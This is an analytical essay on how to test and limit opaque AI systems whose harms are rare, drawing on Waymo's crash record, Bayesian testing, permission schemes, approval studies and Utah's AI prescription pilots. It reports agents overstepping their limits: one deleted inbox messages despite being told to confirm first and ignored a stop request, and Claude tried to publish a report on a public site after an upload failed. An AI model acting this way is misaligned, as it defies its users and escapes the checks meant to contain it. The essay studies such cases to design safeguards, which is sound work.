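Driverless cars are the best-known case of a system that has to be tested for a rare harm. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The years in brackets assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

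| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% better than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

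The 275 million miles come from the same formula as the hospital's 300,000. The 11 billion figure is much larger because a small difference between two low rates is hard to distinguish from chance. For an improvement of only 5%, Kalra and Paddock's estimate rises to 215 billion miles. They concluded that companies could not settle the question of deaths by test-driving before release.

Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the smallest of the figures for deaths, 275 million miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human at the wheel by September 2025. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles through June 2026. At an earlier count, its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week, so they probably passed 275 million in early July.

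Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had in the same areas. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo chose the human benchmark itself, and the comparison leaves out motorways, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and covers cities that get hardly any snow. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Still, even if human drivers would have had only 29 serious crashes, half the benchmark figure, luck would not explain Waymo's 3.

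The evidence is weaker for deaths alone. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies over that distance, whereas Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark also covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles. Waymo gathered its miles by running a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after it decided to deploy. The company says it uses the crash record as a retrospective check and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether each software release is ready.

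### What prior knowledge is worth

A deployer that already has good reason to think a system is safe should need fewer tests, and it can use Bayesian inference to calculate how many. It assigns a probability to each possible error rate before testing, then shifts those probabilities towards the rates that best fit the results. But hardly anyone can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate.

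With conservative Bayesian inference, the deployer makes a single claim, states its confidence in that claim, and assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked with a simple case in which an expert makes one claim about a system. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident that its tool errs at most once in a million cases. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that the tool fails every time, so before any tests the hospital has to assume a chance of just over 5% that it will fail on the next patient. A few error-free cases rule out a tool that bad, and further ones rule out less obvious dangers.

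Let θ be the hospital's confidence that the error rate is no higher than some very low value ε, and let p be the break-even rate. After n clean cases, its confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the worst case because it puts all the doubt just above p, and a tool that is only slightly too dangerous is more likely to pass the tests than a more dangerous one.

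The table applies this to the tool with a break-even rate of 1 in 100,000, taking ε as 1 in a million. The last column uses a looser standard, that the expected harm not exceed the benefit, again under the worst assumptions about the doubt.

| Confidence before testing | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for expected harm to equal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 31,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 | 9,400 |
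| 90% | 83,000 | 4,400 |
| 95% | none | 2,100 |

Under the 95% standard, a hospital that starts out 50% confident saves none of the usual 300,000 test cases, while one that starts out 90% confident saves almost three quarters of them. Limiting use saves far more, cutting the testing a hundredfold. Prior knowledge reduces testing more under the looser standard. A hospital that began by treating every error rate as equally likely would estimate the chance of an error at 1/(n + 2) after n cases without an error, and would need about 100,000 such cases to break even.

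A bank that bears its own losses over many loans can reasonably use expected harm as its standard. For deaths, the 95% standard seems better, because a dangerous tool endangers every patient it is used on. But as the bottom row shows, a deployer that is confident enough can meet that standard without any testing. This is a practical worry because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it too much. Requiring both standards would at least make the most confident hospital test the tool on 2,100 cases.

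Littlewood and Strigini consider whether a supplier's record can justify confidence in its next product. If all n of its earlier products met the target, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would justify 90% confidence. But showing that even one of those eight products erred less than once in a million cases would have taken about 3 million cases without an error. Littlewood and Strigini also know of no convincing way to measure whether a new program is similar enough to the old ones. Nor can a little testing make up for weak confidence beforehand. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours without failure that a system will probably run for a million must have thought the odds of that were nearly even before the test.

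When a model is opaque, the best grounds for confidence are often outside it, such as a simple rule that sends everyone with chest pain to a doctor. The hospital can check that rule.

### Certificates for black-box systems

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a way to use test results to certify systems that a deployer can reach only through a supplier's interface. Mouzouni asks the system each test question ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and takes the most common answer. The reliability level is the number of questions for which that answer is acceptable, divided by one more than the total number of questions.

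Five models from 2025 scored between 66.5% and 96.8% on five sets of questions about mathematics, general knowledge, films and code. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on 500 school mathematics questions, and Mouzouni could say with 95% confidence that its true rate was at least 92.9%. Newer models would do better. Applying the method to GPT-4.1 on all five sets cost only about $84.

The expected-loss rule converts such a certificate into a limit on how much an error may cost. If the error rate may be as high as 7.1% and each case brings a benefit of €20, the limit is about €280. Even a perfect score on 500 questions would only rule out error rates above 0.6%, which would raise the limit to roughly €3,300. That could be enough for sorting support tickets, but not for triage.

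The certificate also covers only the most frequent of ten answers, so a deployer that asks each question once in daily use can't rely on it. Despite the paper's title, Mouzouni tested models on single questions, not agents on long tasks. An agent with an independent 1% chance of error at each of 50 steps completes only about 60% of its tasks without a mistake.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

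All these calculations assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose the hospital's 300,000 clean cases were all adults, and it then opens a children's ward that accounts for 5% of its patients. If the tool makes a fatal error with one child in 500, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times the break-even rate. Testing on adults would not have revealed this. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for using a system's reliability in one setting to calculate its reliability in another. Mouzouni warns that a certificate based on public test questions doesn't apply to a deployer's own work, and recommends testing on a few hundred labelled cases from where the system will be used.

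Updates cause a similar problem. The hospital needs six years to see 300,000 patients, and few suppliers will leave a model unchanged for that long. Strictly, testing must start again from zero with each new version, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Mouzouni advises rerunning a fixed set of old cases, which is sensible where the right answers are on file. This works less well for a tool whose advice changes what staff do, since the old records can't show how staff would have reacted to the new version.

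Errors also tend to cluster, and when they do, the number of cases overstates the evidence. If a faulty connection attaches the wrong records to every patient until somebody notices, the hospital should count days rather than patients. A year without such a day shows only that such days probably happen less than about three times a year, even if the hospital saw 50,000 patients. A hospital that runs two models side by side also can't simply multiply their error rates. If each errs once in 1,000 cases, both will err on the same case once in a million cases only if their errors are independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every program.

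A record can look clean because nobody recognised the errors. Many developers now have one language model mark another's answers, and Mouzouni found that such a judge, called once, approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers it was given. On programming tasks, GPT-4.1 accepted 91.5% of its own solutions, although only 64.6% passed the tests. If a judge misses a share m of the errors, the number of clean cases needed rises to about 3/(p(1 − m)). For the triage tool, a judge that missed 90% of errors would raise the requirement from 300,000 cases to 3 million. A hospital can estimate m by including known errors in the cases it sends to the judge.

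The hardest input to defend is the cost of the harm. The hospital chose €2 million, but a figure of €10 million would require 1.5 million clean cases. The formula also lets small savings for many people outweigh a death, which many people would reject whatever value was put on the death. Where existing practice causes the same harm, the hospital can avoid choosing a figure by requiring the tool to cause fewer deaths than its nurses do. If the nurses miss 1 emergency in 10,000, about 30,000 clean cases would show that the tool does better. A new kind of harm, such as a weapon attacking people on its own mistaken judgment, has no existing rate to compare against. If the deployer believes no sum could offset the harm, the break-even rate is zero, and no number of clean cases is enough.

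## Limits on use that make up for missing knowledge

A deployer who cannot lower a system's error rate can still lower the harm its errors do. Over a given period, the expected harm H is roughly

H = n × p × (1 − d) × c

where n is the number of cases the system handles, p is the share in which it makes a harmful error, d is the share of those errors that somebody catches in time, and c is the harm from an error that nobody catches. Each limit on use acts mainly on one of these four.

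| Limit | Example for a triage tool | Acts mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task, excluded cases | Ranks eye complaints, never chest pain | Error rate (p) |
| Bounds on place, time and volume | One ward, 50 patients a day | Number of cases (n) |
| Reversible actions, spending caps, least access | Can reorder the queue but cannot send anyone home | Harm per error (c) |
| Referral of doubtful cases | Passes patients with no recorded blood pressure to a nurse | Errors caught (d) |
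| Human approval | A nurse confirms every urgency level | Errors caught (d) |

The hospital sets n itself and can often cap c. It has to measure p and d, and it may be badly wrong about both.

### Keeping unfamiliar cases away

The simplest way to limit a system's use is to exclude the cases it handles badly. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, for example, excludes some drugs. This works only if a person or a simple rule can recognise the excluded cases. Chest pain is easy to recognise because patients complain of it, but it is hard to tell which patients are unlike those in the training data.

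Driving has the most developed version of this limit. A manufacturer specifies an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its system is meant to drive. These can include types of road, areas, speeds, weather, time of day and required features such as lane markings. Under SAE International's standard on driving automation, a level 3 system at the edge of its domain alerts a person to take over, while a level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe condition by itself, for instance by pulling over. A level 4 system therefore has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, as well as drive competently within it.

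A car can detect some edges of its permitted area by comparing its position with a map, but other edges move. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car controlling traffic. Days later Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet.

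A map shows where the freeway is, but may not show that a crew closed a lane an hour ago. The car has to detect the closure itself, and if it fails, it also fails to detect that it should not be there. The same perception fault then causes the bad driving and disables the limit meant to contain it. The state's freeway ban is much cruder and also stops trips that would have gone well, but a car can comply with it by following a map. Waymo's crash record could not have settled the matter either, because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

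*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, applies similar limits to robots. Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site, so a good record in a care home does not count towards permission to work in a private house. When something unexpected happens, the robot should secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait. If a care-home resident asks it for insulin, it should refuse and call a nurse. To do that, it first has to recognise that the request is outside its task, which is the same problem as in the Waymo case. Eide and Holt present the scheme for others to test.

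### Limiting what an error can reach

Other limits leave the system's mistakes alone and restrict their effects. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, developed this approach for extreme cases in which people lose control of an AI system. Researchers do not agree on which abilities would make that possible, or at what level. The report therefore concentrates on three things outside the system:

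- The deployment context is the task together with the place of use. An army could use a model to transcribe old documents or to help select targets, and an error would matter far more in the second job.
- Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code.
- Permissions determine what it may do with them. An assistant might have access to a social media site to read posts but no permission to publish any.

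For each affordance, the deployer asks whether the task requires it, then works out every action it would make possible, some of which may be unexpected. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could give itself more computing power or wider privileges. Stix and colleagues would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

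A deployer can set these limits without knowing how the model works, but must know what an email account or a set of credentials can be used to do. This is ordinary technical knowledge, and a hospital or bank can hire people who have it.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme that rates what an AI system is able to do separately from what it is allowed to do. The distinction matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as databases and email, because it is tempting to let them do everything they can. Zheng, Dong and colleagues work at the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote the scheme for its own reviews.

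| Level | What the agent can do (C1–C5) | What the agent may do (A1–A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Perform a single task that a person starts |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that people define | Carry out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete a whole workflow from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each step |
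| 5 | Run and adapt an entire operation | Run operations under policies set beforehand |

A reviewer first rates the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it could have. The reviewer then considers the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who would be accountable, and chooses the permission level at which the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level, A1, is too risky, the company has to redesign the application.

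One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent sends one agent to find the gaps, another to read the logs for the cause, and a third to start a job that fills in the missing data. Each agent rates C3 by itself, but the system rates C4 because together they plan and complete a workflow. The company runs it at A3, where a person approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depend on the repaired records. It does not restrict the system further, because staff can check the results against the true data and undo the repairs.

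A second system advises engineers on oil-field equipment, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but runs at A2, so it only gives advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against a known right answer, and wrongly sized equipment cannot be corrected once it is down the well.

In both cases the decision depends on whether staff can check and reverse the output, and hardly at all on what happens inside the models. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates or incidents, so the examples illustrate how to choose a level but don't show that the choice prevented harm. Capability is also a poor upper bound on permission for some systems, such as an automatic emergency brake, which does very little reasoning but has to act without waiting for human approval.

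An engineer who sees only a permission level, such as "A3", does not know which accounts the agent may open or how much it may spend. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) puts those details in an operating envelope. The envelope lists permitted and prohibited actions; the accounts, data, tools and business partners within scope; any required approvals; budgets; an expiry date; and the conditions for passing a case to a person or withdrawing permission.

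One example is a fictional bank's assistant that explains bills and arranges payments. It may look up accounts and prepare a payment on its own, but the client must approve each payment. The approval covers one exact account, payee, amount, currency and date. If the payee changes afterwards, the payment service rejects the payment. If a request times out after the money has gone, the bank checks what happened before anyone tries again, so the client doesn't pay twice. The assistant may not be used for credit scoring or investment trading.

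The bank's payment service enforces these limits, and the assistant has no credentials that would let it bypass them. This matters because a written instruction to an agent is a weak limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. If it had only had permission to read her mail, it could not have deleted anything. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their method leads to better decisions.

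### How much human approval catches

The object-recognition system in Wood and Rebera's example might mistake an unarmed man for a threat. If an officer checks the video first, d is nearly 1. If the system is part of a weapon that fires without approval, d is 0 and c is a human life, though the error rate p is the same. Wood and Rebera also distinguish approval from supervision, in which the system proceeds unless a person intervenes. A supervisor can stop an error only if they notice it in time and can still reach the system.

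The officer can check the system's verdict against separate evidence, but reviewers do much worse when the right answer is less obvious than a missing weapon.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians with sound recommendations averaged 84.9% and those with flawed ones 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14 points. The share of correct leading diagnoses was 90.5% in the first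 group and 76.1% in the second.

Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, so the effect on the other three was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. Use of the AI was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted it. The trial was small and the model is now old, but newer models do not make the result less worrying, because reviewers have even less reason to expect an error if errors become rarer.

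Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test that the company ran with programmers. The 1,053 paid testers worked with Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

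Anthropic was arguing for that checker, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But real users approve 97% of such requests. With d at 13.6%, human approval would remove only about a seventh of the expected harm, while a cap that cuts the harm per error to a hundredth would remove 99% of it.

The decline over a session also means that the limits affect one another. A deployer who asks for more approvals gets worse ones, so capping volume or requiring approval for fewer actions can raise d. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read the plans, though they may reject some for reasons unrelated to safety.

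Incident reports also suggest that approval requests should include more detail about the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing users whether they could undo the action. Rejecting an output should also take no more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting took extra effort.

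Design changes helped physicians too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained three planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light would probably help least with errors that all the models share.

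### Referring only the doubtful cases

If people review a long stream of cases badly, a deployer can send them only the doubtful ones. A fixed rule, such as the one about missing blood pressure, can pick these out, or the system can refer cases in which its confidence is low.

Yan tested whether referring a model's low-confidence decisions to the user would reduce mistakes. A language model sorted 120 software tools by what they could do, such as delete files or send messages, so that a program could apply a user's rules to them. When Yan simulated rules that banned whole types of action, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools that were interrupted or blocked from 4% to 7%. Most of the mistakes remained because the model had made them with high confidence. Yan deliberately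 included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the rates would probably be lower for an ordinary selection.

Letting reviewers set rules in advance also saves them work. Yan asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved or refused every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. Its block rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

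The rules themselves did little harm, since only 15 of the 148 actions that got through ran automatically under an "allow" rule. In 114 of 140 cases people chose "ask", which only postponed the decision, and they later approved about two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Yan added some people to the rule-setting group without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, a deployer who wants a limit to hold when staff are busy should prefer "never" wherever the task permits it.

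### Limits that miss the danger

A deployer can enforce a limit perfectly and still have chosen the wrong one. A hospital using the pneumonia network could have excluded children and pregnant women as a precaution, but it had no obvious reason to exclude asthmatics. Wood and Rebera point out that biases can also distort the choice of limits. For example, trust in machines can make handing over a task look safer than it is.

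Limits on single actions also miss harm that comes from combining them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action. Suppose a bank's agent may read customer records, create spreadsheets and send email. Each permission is reasonable, but with all three the agent can send the customer list to a stranger. A reviewer who sees only the last step sees an email with an attachment. The bank would do better to limit the result by having its mail server block outgoing customer data.

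Blocking one route can also lead an agent to try another. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site before an automated checker stopped it. A list of permitted destinations would have excluded that site even if nobody had thought of it, unlike a list of forbidden actions, which would have had to include it.

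### Can someone who knows too little still set limits?

Wood and Rebera's condition suggests an objection to the whole approach. According to this objection, limits cannot make up for missing knowledge, because anyone who knows too little about a system to deploy it also knows too little to choose its limits.

The objection holds for limits that depend on knowing the system's weaknesses. A hospital has to know which cases a tool handles badly before it can exclude them, and how often the tool is confidently wrong before it can set a confidence threshold for referral.

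Other limits depend only on the setting. If every case went wrong and nobody caught any errors, p would be 1, d would be 0 and the harm would be n × c. A deployer who controls n and c therefore knows the worst outcome without knowing the error rate. Suppose a bank lets an agent refund disputed charges of up to €50 each, at most 100 times a day, and its payment system enforces both caps. The agent's refunds cannot cost the bank more than €5,000 a day, whatever the agent does. To choose those caps, the bank needs to know its own finances and how soon its staff would notice a problem.

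A hospital can similarly limit how long patients wait. The higher estimate of mortality from a torn aorta is 2% an hour, so if a nurse examines every patient within 30 minutes, whatever the tool's ranking, a wrong rank can add at most about one percentage point to the risk of dying from one before the examination. To rely on this limit, the hospital needs to know how quickly a torn aorta can kill and whether it has enough nurses to see everyone in time, but not why the tool makes mistakes.

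For uses with a low ceiling of this kind, Wood and Rebera's condition is stricter than necessary. Knowing how severe the errors can be is enough to set safe limits, even if the deployer knows next to nothing about how the system works. Guidance for American banks also allows some models that are not fully validated to be used under tight limits. A ceiling does not make a system worth using, though, since an agent that gets every refund wrong wastes money even with a limit of €5,000 a day.

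Limits on use cannot make up for missing knowledge when they cannot keep the possible harm low. An agent that can run any code and reach the internet has no clear maximum harm, so the deployer has to remove some of that access or learn much more about how the agent behaves. With a weapon, a single error may be intolerable, so limiting it to one use does not help. Limits on area and time can lower the severity if they keep the weapon away from people, for example by confining it to an empty stretch of sea. The commander then has to know that no fishing boats are there, which does not require understanding the software. A city has no such empty area, so the commander would need good evidence of how often the system mistakes a person for a target.

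## Permissions that widen with evidence and can be withdrawn

Much of the evidence about an opaque system comes only from real use, but a deployer should not allow much real use without evidence. A staged permission gets round this by starting under tight limits and loosening them only when the deployer has gathered stated evidence. It has five parts, illustrated here with an invented triage tool:

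- A starting scope. The tool ranks only eye complaints, and a nurse confirms every rank.
- Evidence to collect. Eye doctors record how urgent each case turned out to be.
- A rule for moving up. After 1,000 cases with no urgent patient ranked too low, the nurse checks ranks afterwards instead of beforehand.
- A rule for moving down. One patient harmed by a wrong rank brings back confirmation by a nurse.
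- Someone with power to stop. The medical director can switch the tool off the same day, and her bonus doesn't depend on its success.

### Three prescription pilots in Utah

Utah is trying staged permissions for AI systems that handle prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive particular rules for a company while it collects data on the product.

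The first company, Doctronic, launched a system in January 2026 that renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had signed the contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, it can renew 191 common drugs, including statins, psychiatric drugs and birth control.

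Legion Health's system renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, it must immediately refer some patients to a clinician, including those who have suicidal thoughts, show signs of mania or are pregnant. Nolla Health's system goes further and issues new prescriptions, for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

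| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Issues new acne prescriptions |
| Physician approves each case before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |

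To earn wider permissions, Legion's system must agree with the reviewing physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's contract requires the company to measure agreement with physicians, among other things, but sets no minimum score. The company's evidence before launch was a study of urgent care, a different task from renewing a heart drug for the third year. Its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the 500 visits studied.

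Published descriptions of Doctronic's steps also conflict. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a law firm's summary, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the contract sets the number at 250 patients in total. The drug list has at least eight classes, so the law firm's version would mean at least 2,000 reviews. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare describes a check of 10% of cases, which would leave 900 of the 1,000 unchecked, but under the contract physicians review them all.

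### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and they argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because a physician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether new side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this check may stay on poor treatment for months or years.

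Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle answered that the company was following the process as designed, with physicians overseeing every prescription in the first phase (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. The state also kept the power to change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

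This is a good reason not to halt phase one, but it doesn't apply to phase two, when prescriptions go out before a physician has seen them. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose any move to such autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. The contract sets no numbers for the benchmarks, so neither the board nor the company can say in advance what would count as missing one.

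The dispute also made clear that the board can only advise, while the state's AI office and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The office that negotiated the pilot therefore has the main power to stop it. That office knows the system well, but stopping the pilot would mean admitting that its own vetting had failed. It has since formed a working group with the board, which at least lets outsiders see the data.

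### Results so far

The state's published results cover Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations and agreed with 91% of the renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, an example TechTarget gives. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

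The 97% is generous because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, which could only raise the total. A fair second opinion would also have covered a sample of the approved cases. Both figures are below the 98% that Legion has to exceed, so Doctronic would not have passed under Legion's rule with these results.

Yet the second physician overruled the first in about six of every nine disputed cases, so two physicians disagreed on at least 6% of the recommended renewals. Legion's rule requires an AI and a physician to agree more often than these physicians did. Legion might meet that standard because psychiatric renewals are easier to judge or because its reviewers approve too readily, and nobody could tell which from the percentage alone.

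The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the system's safety record about three months after launch. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found some weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

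Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. If that was because it had not yet treated 250 patients, phase two would take more than two years at the same pace, but the contract allows only 12 months plus one extension of up to 12 more. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Nolla's system is now prescribing to some patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

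So the state had approved AI to write new prescriptions when the first pilot, at last report, had not finished the first phase of renewing old ones. The products are different, and acne creams are a fairly safe place to start. But even if each company's permission widens step by step, the programme as a whole can widen faster. Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, thinks most of Doctronic's drugs are low-risk but warns of this sort of creep.

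### What 250 cases can establish

A pass mark is applied only to the cases that physicians reviewed, and the system's true rate of disagreement may be higher than the rate in that sample. If they found no disagreements, the highest true rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed. The 3 rises to 4.7 with one disagreement, about 9 with four and just under 16 with nine.

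| Result | Where it applies | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 4 disagreements in 250 | The most Legion may have in its first stage | 3.6% |
| 9 disagreements in 1,000 | The most Legion may have in its second stage | 1.6% |
| No serious error in 100 | A clean first stage for Nolla | 3% |
| No serious error in 500 | Clean first and second stages for Nolla | 0.6% |
| No serious error in 1,250 | Clean first and second stages for Doctronic or Legion | 0.24% |

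To show with 95% confidence that the true agreement was above 98%, Legion could have at most one disagreement in the first 250 cases, not four. To show with the same confidence that it was above 99%, Legion could have at most four disagreements in the next 1,000 cases, not nine.

A stricter rule would also hold back good systems more often, so it is worth asking how the present one sorts good from bad. The chance of passing each stage depends on how often the system and the physicians really disagree:

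| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing at 250 | Chance of passing at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

The second stage sorts systems well, but the first is rather loose. A system with a 2% rate of disputed prescriptions, which does not meet the 98% standard, has a 44% chance of passing the first stage. That stage is the last in which a physician sees each prescription before the patient gets the drug. If a system with a 3% rate passed, it would produce about 30 disputed prescriptions in the next 1,000, and physicians would find each one only afterwards.

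The state could reduce that number without changing the result by stopping the second stage at the tenth disagreement, because the system has already failed by then. At a 3% disagreement rate, this would happen after about 330 patients on average.

A record of 1,250 cases with no serious error rules out only error rates above 0.24%, and a rate of 0.24% would mean 120 serious errors a year among 50,000 patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the errors are and how often physicians make the same ones. The calculation assumes that physicians recognise every serious error. If they caught only one in five, the same record would rule out only rates above 1.2%.

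The cases are also spread unevenly. Doctronic's pilot has 250 patients and 191 drugs, an average of between one and two cases per drug. A drug that accounts for one renewal in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among 250 renewals. The pilot could therefore finish phase one with an excellent score based almost entirely on blood-pressure pills and statins. This problem would be much smaller under the law firm's version of the rule, which requires 250 cases for every class.

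### Why agreement does not measure severity

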